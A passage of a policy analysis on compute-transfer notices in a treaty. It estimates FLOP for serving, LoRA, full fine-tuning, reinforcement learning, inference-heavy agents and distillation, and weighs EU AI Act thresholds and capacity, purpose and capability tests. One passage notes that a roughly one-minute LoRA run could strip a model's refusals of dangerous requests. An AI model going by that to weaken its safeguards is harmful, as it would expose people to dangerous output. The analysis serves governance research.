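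The calculation leaves out the memory that each agent needs for the text it is working on. If each eight-chip server runs 79 agents and the weights take up 200 gigabytes, each agent has about 5.5 gigabytes. According to Artificial Analysis' *All articles*, coding agents routinely work with more than 100,000 tokens of text. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that much text needs about 33 gigabytes, so each server could hold only 13 agents and the whole cluster about 1,600. Newer designs store the text much more compactly. Agents also spend part of their time waiting for tools to finish, so a cluster can run more of them than the simple division gives. It is fair to say that 1,000 chips can serve thousands of agents, but the assumptions are too rough to support a figure as precise as "nearly 10,000".

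Newer chips have improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A notice that counted only H100-equivalents would increasingly understate the capacity received by a customer who rents chips to serve models.

### When serving gives the customer more

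Serving scales down much better than pretraining does. A customer that rents a tenth as many chips for serving can run a tenth as many agents, each as capable as before. If it rents only a tenth of the chips it needs for a frontier training run, it gets a worse model, perhaps worse than those it could download for free.

This matters because the free models are good. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A foreign intelligence agency with 1,000 rented chips would gain far more by running a few thousand copies of such a model than by spending three months training its own. It might still want to train one for secrecy or to use data that nobody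 else has, but not for general capability.

Training can instead yield more than serving on a cluster the size of Tencent's in Japan (37,500 H100-equivalents). Such a cluster could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in eleven weeks, and the customer could then serve the resulting model at home. If the cluster were used for serving, it would run about 370,000 agents under the same simple assumptions, but only until the contract ended.

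Even at that scale, though, being able to keep trained weights permanently is less valuable than it seems. A model trained today will be out of date long before the five-to-seven-year contracts that Carnegie expects in Southeast Asia end. A customer with secure access for that long could keep switching to better models and might never need to train its own.

Outputs can last as well. A chip design, a working piece of software or a list of security flaws is just as useful after the provider closes the account, and a customer can also use outputs to train another model. Serving can also make up for some training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model can solve harder problems by making many attempts or reasoning for longer, sometimes using as much compute as a small training run. It concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That seems right,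 but the benefit of extra computation depends on what the model can already do, so a customer with a weak model can't expect to reach the frontier by running it more.

The leading labs treat serving as no less valuable a use of their chips than training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and research (including training), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware and could have moved more of it to training if that had been clearly worth more. This split is evidence about commercial value, which can differ from strategic value, but income from serving helps pay for the next training run.

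Pretraining's advantage is that the customer keeps the weights. This matters more if the weights are better than any the customer already has or could download, but a company renting out bare machines will seldom know whether they will be when it signs the contract.

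## Placing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A customer can get new weights of its own without pretraining a model, by further training an open-weight model or one from a provider's list. "Fine-tuning" can mean twenty minutes on one server or several weeks on a thousand chips, so a clause that covers or exempts fine-tuning regardless of how much compute it uses will treat very different customers alike.

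### Three jobs on the same model

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and the customer trains it on H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, as in the previous section.

The smallest jobs usually use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The software freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of extra ones, known as an adapter. A model's weights are stored in large grids. LoRA might supplement a grid of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns with two thin grids, one 10,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 10,000. Multiplying the thin grids gives a full-size grid of corrections to add to the original. The original holds 100 million weights and the thin grids hold 320,000, about 0.3 percent as many. An adapter for the whole model would take up about 640 megabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the model.

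LoRA saves less computation than this suggests. The chips skip only one of the three calculations in training, the one that works out corrections to the frozen weights, so each token takes about 4N FLOP instead of 6N. For 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the total is:

4 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

One server with eight H100s could do this in about 21 minutes.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight by the same procedure as pretraining. With 10 billion tokens, roughly the text of 75,000 long books, it takes:

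6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The chips must also hold a correction and some running averages for every weight, which typically brings the memory to 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 terabytes. That requires at least three eight-chip servers, which would take about a week to finish the job. The job would still use about a five-hundredth of the compute of the 90-day pretraining run in the previous section.

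In a large reinforcement-learning run, the model makes several attempts at each task. The software compares each attempt's score with the average for that task to decide which attempts to make more likely, then updates the weights. The chips that generate attempts load the new weights, and the cycle repeats many times.

Suppose the developer uses a million tasks, with 20 attempts at each and 50,000 tokens per attempt. That makes a trillion tokens. Leaving out the scoring, the cost is:

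- generating the attempts: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP;
- updating the weights: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Job | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 10 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 10 seconds |
| Full fine-tuning | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 4 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 41 days |

The reinforcement-learning run takes 200,000 times as much computation as the LoRA job, and about a quarter as much as pretraining the model.

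### Training that looks like inference

Generating attempts is inference. In this example it accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP but more than half of the chips' time. The table's figure of 41 days is based on 10 percent utilization while generating and 40 percent while updating, so the chips spend about 23 days generating and 18 days updating. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference.

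Generation's share of compute grows if the developer discards attempts. When all 20 attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, none is better than the average and the model has nothing to learn from them. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the attempts, generation rises to 57 percent of the FLOP and 84 percent of the chip time. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that researchers report how they divide compute between generation, updates and scoring, as well as the total.

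The chips that generate attempts can also be far from the chips that update the weights. Attempts don't depend on one another, so the generating chips don't need the fast links that pretraining does. They need only the tasks and a recent copy of the weights, which can be kept current by sending just the weights that changed. *AuroraRL* (2026), which describes a system with one central trainer and generation spread over several clouds and regions, found that only about 1 percent of weights change at each step. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that is a billion weights, or about 4 gigabytes per update if each new value and its position together take four bytes.

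Developers already work this way. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a code-editor company, built a programming model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Another company, Fireworks AI, generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After every step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. The model has about a trillion parameters, but the changes compressed to a few gigabytes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a live test of a similar method over the public internet.

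Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia and uses them only to generate attempts for the run above. It keeps a quarter of the attempts and updates the weights on about 190 of its own chips at home. The Malaysian provider supplies 84 percent of the chip time, but its chips never do a backward pass. They receive tasks and send out about 2 megabytes of text per second. If the customer updates the weights after every 1,000 tasks, they also receive a 4-gigabyte file every 34 minutes. From the outside, this looks much like a company serving a model to its users. Under a rule that covers only training, the provider would have nothing to report, and neither would anyone else, since the customer owns the chips that do the updates.

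Some providers would know more about a customer's work than a company renting out bare machines. One that hosts the model can see the customer replacing the weights every half hour, and one that sells reinforcement learning as a product knows that the customer is doing reinforcement learning. Moonshot described Fireworks' service as a "hosted RL and inference platform" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

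A limit on outside connections, which Scher and Thiergart suggest to distinguish inference from pretraining, would help less here. In the Malaysian example, each group of 128 chips would need to receive about 2 megabytes per second to keep its weights current and would send out about a quarter of a megabyte of text per second. Only a very tight limit would interfere with that. Scher and Thiergart designed their checks around pretraining in 2024 and noted that agreements might later have to focus on inference or post-training (the training that follows pretraining).

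Sometimes the same chips serve customers and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one serving system that does both, and *ROSE* (2026) describes a way to generate attempts on chips that are serving other models, when those chips are idle. Cursor also trains its model on real users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. An answer can therefore both serve a paying user and provide training material, and no measurement of the chips could place it in only one category.

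### How much compute goes in after pretraining

Exempting everything after pretraining could exempt most of the compute used to make a model. According to the *Composer 2.5* page, 85 percent of the compute behind that model went into additional training and reinforcement learning, and 15 percent went into the Kimi base model.

Cursor doesn't specify whether it counted FLOP, chip-hours or money. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a count in chip-hours would overstate its share of the FLOP. But even if Cursor counted chip-hours, and training ran at 35 percent utilization for the base model and 5 percent for the later stages (the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges), the later stages would have taken about 0.8 times the FLOP of the base.

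*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, describes post-training as "moderately compute-intensive". Cursor is a special case because it got its base model from another lab and could spend all its own compute on the later stages, whereas a lab that pretrains its own models needs compute for pretraining as well. But a foreign customer with a few thousand rented chips has strong reason to do what Cursor did. If it does, a rule limited to pretraining will not cover any of the compute it rents.

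Such a customer can gain a lot. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3 percent and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but well behind GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training alone, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o.

It isn't clear that post-training's share of compute will keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models with 20 million to 680 million parameters by stopping pretraining at different points and spending the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. The best split put nearly all of a small budget into pretraining and a larger share of bigger budgets into reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*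 (November 2026) found that pretraining should get the largest share and that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Both studies are far from the scale of a leading lab, but a treaty drafter still can't safely assume that post-training will stay small.

### Four rules a drafter could choose

A drafter could exempt fine-tuning, cover it above a fixed number of FLOP, cover it above a share of the base model's compute, or count all stages together. The table applies each rule to the example jobs, using a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP and a base model that took 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. The exemption in the table includes reinforcement learning.

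| Job on the provider's chips | Fine-tuning exempt | More than 10²³ FLOP of training | More than a third of the base model's compute | More than 10²³ FLOP over all stages, including generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | No notice | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Full fine-tuning | No notice | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| Reinforcement learning, whole run | No notice | Notice | No notice | Notice |
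| Reinforcement learning, generation only | No notice | No notice | No notice | Notice |

Exempting fine-tuning would spare thousands of small customers from paperwork, but the exemption would be easy to abuse. A customer could download a free model, train it on another 5 trillion tokens and call the job fine-tuning because it started from an existing model. The stages of training are also blending together. Cursor's work on Kimi included a long phase of "continued pretraining" on code. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixes data from an earlier stage of training into reinforcement learning, which often gives better results than keeping the stages separate.

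A fixed threshold avoids arguments over names and is fairly easy to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let companies estimate their training compute from the number of chips, hours, peak speed and utilization, with an error of up to 30 percent. A compute provider knows all of these except utilization, and it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's compute by assuming 100 percent utilization, without looking at the customer's code.

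Fixed thresholds go out of date, though. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. In April the Commission had still not committed to changing that number, which dates from 2023. A treaty would probably be harder to amend.

One objection to any compute threshold is that small runs sometimes change a model's behaviour greatly. Suppose 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each were enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. With LoRA, that would take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about a minute on one server. A report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, considers both measuring changes in behaviour directly and using proxies such as the compute spent on a modification. It calls for experiments to test how well the proxies track changes in behaviour.

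The objection is correct, but it isn't a good reason to lower the threshold for notices. A compute notice is meant to reveal large transfers, and renting a server for a minute isn't one. A threshold low enough to catch that job would also catch an enormous number of harmless ones, and the customer could avoid it by using its own machine. Rules on releasing models or safeguards in fine-tuning services are better ways to protect a model's refusals. States should not treat the absence of a notice as evidence that nobody has made a model more dangerous.

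### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, not the company that runs the chips. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, another company that modifies the model takes on those duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifying company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the Act's "systemic risk" class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

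The European Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a bigger model. A fixed compute threshold would let someone modifying a small model use far more data than someone modifying a large one before the duties applied. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases in which modifiers exceed the threshold as exceptional.

The April 2025 draft was much stricter. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the full fine-tuning job above would exceed. Under the final text, the same job would have to be about 170 times larger to reach the threshold. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, describes the draft threshold as already relative to the original model, which is hard to reconcile with a single figure.

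The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the guidelines since. Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, but the Commission's own text is dated 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date is probably a misprint. The guidelines aren't binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Composer 2.5 would easily pass the one-third test, even on the least favourable assumptions about Cursor's 85 percent. The reinforcement-learning run above would not, because its 8 × 10²³ FLOP is only 26 percent of the base model's training compute. But if the customer couldn't find out or estimate the base model's compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, and the same run would use 24 times that much.

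The relative test makes some sense for deciding who should document a model, but it works badly for deciding when a compute transfer requires notice. The more compute the base model took to train, the more a customer can use without notice. A third of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the total used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Orrick points out that the rule also applies only to companies other than the original developer. In a treaty, that exception would let a lab rent any amount of foreign compute without notice to keep training its own model.

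### Counting all stages together

The AI Act counts compute more broadly to determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, adding together pretraining, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission expects the developer to count the compute used to generate all 100. The same logic would cover discarded attempts in reinforcement learning. For models outside the class, the Commission's guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which may exclude generation. A treaty should use one definition for every model and include generation in it.

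It should also leave out the compute someone else spent on the base model. Otherwise the 21-minute LoRA job would require a notice, because training its base model took far more than 10²³ FLOP. The relevant total is the compute the customer has received from foreign providers, whatever stage the customer used it for.

This rule is the hardest to evade by renaming a job, but states would struggle to check the totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures, and none has an independent technical way to tell whether someone has used fine-tuning or split a run to get around a threshold. The Malaysian provider in the example can count the FLOP it supplies, but it can't tell whether the attempts will go into training. It would need an honest declaration from the customer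 or a clause that counts heavy inference whatever its purpose.

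## Deciding whether large-scale inference and AI agents need notice

A clause that counted heavy inference whatever its purpose would cover the Malaysian provider in the previous section's example, but also companies that rent chips to run chatbots or translate web pages for millions of people. Whether such a broad clause is justified depends on what else a foreign customer can gain by running a finished model on a very large scale.

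### How extra computation improves results

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer, writing thousands of tokens before it answers. This lets it work through a problem in steps and backtrack from mistakes. The computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

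1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain from more attempts is smaller. The customer also has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when a program can check a proof or when an attack on a test computer either works or doesn't, but much harder for an essay or a business plan.

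Customers can also run agents in teams. One agent divides up a large task, some work on the parts, and others check for errors. A team can finish sooner than a single agent and take on work too long for one agent to keep track of, but agents can also pass mistakes on to one another.

The gains can be very large. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system for playing the board game Go from the AI lab DeepMind. Without looking ahead, the final model had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With a search procedure that called the model thousands of times to explore possible continuations, the rating was 5,185, far above any human's. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won.

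A customer can therefore use rented chips to run more copies of a model or to get better work from each copy, but not both at once. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks.

### Ord's argument about training thresholds

Ord argues that this kind of scaling undermines rules that apply only to models above a training compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that each tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. Estimates in the underlying research range from about threefold to tenfold, and some come from board games. The table applies that range to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and shows how much training compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well.

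| Inference per task | Low estimate (3.2-fold) | Ord's estimate (5-fold) | High estimate (10-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁸ |

Ord estimates that the model would perform like one trained with compute above the EU threshold if it used 100 times the usual inference, and like one above the revoked US threshold of 10²⁶ if it used 1,000 times, even though its own training run would have crossed neither threshold.

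Using 10,000 times as many tokens as normal on a task takes little hardware if only a few tasks matter. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, the longer one would take 10 million. One eight-chip H100 server running a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10 percent utilization could generate them in about 42 minutes. Doing the same for every user of a popular chatbot would take 10,000 times the usual number of chips.

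However, many methods of using extra inference reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing, and Ord thought that a model like GPT-4 might gain nothing from most of a 100,000-fold increase. But labs were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI's o3 made good use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Defenders of training thresholds have mostly conceded the gap but argue that the thresholds are still useful. According to *Beyond Training*, Pistillo and colleagues want to keep them alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues, who offer the most detailed defence, limit their proposal to training and leave inference as an open problem. Hooker, a critic, denies that training compute and risk have a stable relationship.

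A stronger reply is that models need extra training to make good use of long reasoning, so a threshold that counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining will catch some of the models that worry Ord. Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models with this kind of training, but thinks it would make the rules more complicated and less clear. Ord was also writing when pretraining seemed to have stalled at about GPT-4's level, but total training compute has kept growing since then. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as GPT-4. Training thresholds therefore still separate some models from others, though badly.

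Adding inference to such a threshold creates a further problem. Ord notes that the existing rules try to identify dangerous models, whereas the new rule would depend on how somebody uses a model. This is a serious difficulty for a law about models, but it matters much less for a compute notice, which is about how much computing a customer gets. Ord's argument is therefore a better reason for counting serving capacity in a treaty than for rewriting the AI Act.

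### What large teams of agents have done

The most striking result so far is in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to a September 2026 Live Science article, *Why would you ruin your career?*

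That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. It may not have taken many chips. By the rough figures in the earlier comparison of training and serving, 10,000 agents need 1,000 to 6,000 H100s if the model has 100 billion active parameters, and several times more if it is much larger. A foreign customer could rent that many chips for four days without attracting much attention.

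The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable human starting point. Either way, the run shows that a few days of inference can produce a historic result when the model is strong enough and a computer can check the answer.

AI research is messier than mathematics, but inference has become an input there too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November:

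- agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, without anyone stepping in;
- on tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent;
- the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at OpenAI's list prices.

At $2,400 a day, each researcher would spend $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median in mid-August at a little over $600 a day. Spending seems to have roughly quadrupled in two months, though part of the increase may come from researchers moving to more expensive models.

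These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's researchers want a great deal of inference, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although they said OpenAI's coding agent helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

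Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

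Outside evidence also supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving on well-defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, according to The Rundown AI. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

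Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. By the same rough figures as before, they would need between 3,000 and 19,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the agents may have used less than 2 percent of its compute, or several times that if they ran on a much larger model. AI research also needs chips for experiments and training runs, and OpenAI says compute is one of the limits on its progress. A foreign lab that rented chips only for agents would have none for testing the agents' ideas.

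OpenAI and Anthropic also ran all these agents on models they had already trained. A foreign customer that rented the same number of chips would also need an equally good model to repeat the results. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in June, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A gap of four months can matter, because Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. So inference is worth a notice mainly when the customer has a strong model, and strong models are becoming easier to get.

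### The case for leaving inference out

Most people who use a served model want help with an email, some code or a customer complaint. If every rental for this kind of work needed a notice, an agency would receive many reports with little useful information. If a report listed only a company's 20,000 chips for inference, the agency could not tell whether they ran a shopping assistant or a national hacking programme.

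The volume of notices is the easier problem to solve. *Beyond Training* points out that training customers are few and commit to long jobs, while inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software. This is a good argument against requiring notice of individual requests, but a weaker one against requiring notice of the capacity a customer rents. Even if all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were rented out, no more than 20,000 customers could have held 1,000 each.

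Commercial secrecy is a harder objection to answer. A company's serving capacity roughly indicates how popular its products are, and a sudden increase may mean a launch is coming. Among the leading labs, only OpenAI has directly disclosed how its total compute has grown, according to Epoch AI. A treaty could require providers to report capacity in broad bands and keep the notices confidential, but a foreign government would still read them. Inspecting individual requests would be worse because it would also expose what users asked.

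The objection that most inference is ordinary is harder to check than it seems. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which has the newest figures on how labs divide their compute, lists a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that spending in 2025 was $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference.

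| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

Anthropic's serving share appears to have fallen while demand for its models grew quickly, but the figures for the two years come from different sources and may not be strictly comparable.

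"Serving customers" is also a narrower category than inference. The agents that help Anthropic's researchers are doing inference, but their compute would naturally count as research, as would the compute that models use to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small part of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax, and nobody outside the labs knows how much of the rest is inference. A clause that exempted "inference" because most of it is consumer chat would also exempt the inference that matters most to AI research.

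There is even less information outside the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. The rest belongs to or serves everyone else, including supermarkets and intelligence agencies.

### Three ways to find the strategic part

A drafter who wants notice of strategic inference but not of shopping assistants could base the test on how much capacity a customer holds, what it uses the capacity for, or how capable its model is. The table applies one version of each test to five customers. The capacity test requires notice when a customer holds more than 5,000 H100-equivalents from one provider. The purpose test covers AI research, cyber operations and military use, based on what the customer declares. The capability test covers any model that performs, with a normal amount of inference,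 at least as well as the best closed model did six months earlier.

| Customer | Capacity | Purpose | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot on 20,000 chips, using the best open-weight model | Notice | No notice | Notice |
| Intelligence agency looking for security flaws with the same model on 1,000 chips | No notice | Notice, if honest | Notice |
| Lab running 10,000 research agents with its own frontier model on 6,000 chips for 88 hours | Notice, unless short rentals are exempt | Notice, if honest | Notice |
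| The same lab with 20,000 chips, split evenly among ten providers | No notice | Notice, if honest | Notice |
| Military laboratory giving an older model 10,000 times the normal inference on 500 chips | No notice | Notice, if honest | No notice |

Capacity is the easiest of the three tests to apply, because providers already bill for it. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data. But this test would require notice for the harmless chatbot but not for the intelligence agency. A customer can also stay under the threshold by splitting its order among providers.

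An agency could detect customers splitting rentals to stay under the threshold if providers also sent it simple records of rentals well below that threshold, including each customer's ultimate parent company. It could then add up the chips each corporate group rents from all providers and look for an unusually large number of rentals just under the threshold. It would learn that a small customer was doing something dangerous only from the results, such as a wave of attacks that investigators traced to rented machines.

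A capacity rule must also specify who holds the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models on their own chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the model's developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Until 2026 OpenAI neither paid for such compute nor booked most of the revenue, while Anthropic did both. If a treaty assigned capacity according to these accounts, it would treat two nearly identical arrangements differently. The threshold would also become outdated quickly, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

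A purpose test comes closest to what states want to know, and some policy proposals already classify compute by purpose. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes that the government identify risky kinds of automated AI research and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift compute to other uses, such as inference and new applications. This is sensible domestic policy, but the risky research also runs on inference, so a provider could not tell whether a company had complied just by knowing that its compute was used for inference.

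Purposes also change quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the model's share of the chips for certain reinforcement-learning work fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI. The company was following its own rules and had no reason to hide the change. A foreign customer that declared a translation service in January could be running research agents by February, and its provider might not notice.

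Even an inspector who can read everything cannot tell some purposes apart. An agent searching a program for security flaws does much the same work whether its owner means to repair them or exploit them. False declarations are easier to expose when they describe a product. If a customer says that it runs a consumer chatbot on 20,000 chips, an inspector can ask for evidence that the chatbot has enough users to need them.

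The capability test covers small customers with strong models, but the provider has to know which model is running. A provider that rents out bare machines doesn't know, and a customer can load a better model the day after the notice. As Ord points out, a model's score also depends on how much inference the tester allows. The military laboratory's older model passes as harmless in a normal test but might not in one with 10,000 times the computation. Repeating the test with increasingly large inference budgets would reveal the problem, but someone would have to pay for it.

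If the line were six months behind the frontier, the test would also cover the best free models, and therefore a very large number of ordinary businesses. Moving the line closer to the frontier would exempt those businesses, but also the intelligence agency.

*Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. It rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

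The labs can answer most of these questions, and some have offered to publish the answers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to report their progress towards self-improving AI. A treaty could require similar reports from large foreign customers, using the provider's capacity notice to decide which customers to ask. The provider would then report only what its billing records contain, and a customer that lied about its purpose would be breaking the rules even if its provider had told the truth.

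## Deciding whether access to a model through an API needs notice

A company that sells API access also keeps billing records, but they measure tokens rather than chips, and the customer never holds the model that produces the tokens. The customer gets the work the model does, such as repaired code or a translated contract, and the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how valuable that work can be. The customer can also save the answers and use them to train its own model, a method known as distillation.

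The host (the company that answers the requests) can stop a customer's work by closing the account, but it cannot switch off a model that the customer has trained on the answers, a practice called distillation. A drafter who would exempt API access from notice because customers can lose it at any time still has to deal with distillation.

### How distillation works

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student. The procedure usually has five steps:

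1. The developer chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants. It can take them from public problem sets, get another model to write them or reuse requests from its own customers.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers. A program can check code and mathematics, and another model can grade the rest.
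4. It fine-tunes the student on the remaining prompts and answers.
5. It tests the student and collects more answers in the areas where the student is still weak.

The student never sees the teacher's weights, but much of a model's skill shows in the text it writes. Suppose the teacher solves an algebra problem in 30 lines. To predict each line from the ones before it, the student has to get better at choosing the next step. After training on many thousands of such solutions, it can often solve problems that neither model has seen before. The student learns much less from final answers alone, so labs now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers try to recover it.

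Distillation also reduces trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a student model that solves a kind of problem 1 percent of the time would need about 100 attempts to succeed once. A teacher model that solves it 80 percent of the time usually provides a correct solution on the first try.

In its 2025 report on its R1 model, the Chinese lab DeepSeek compared two ways of training an existing model with 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, the model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent after a long run of reinforcement learning instead.

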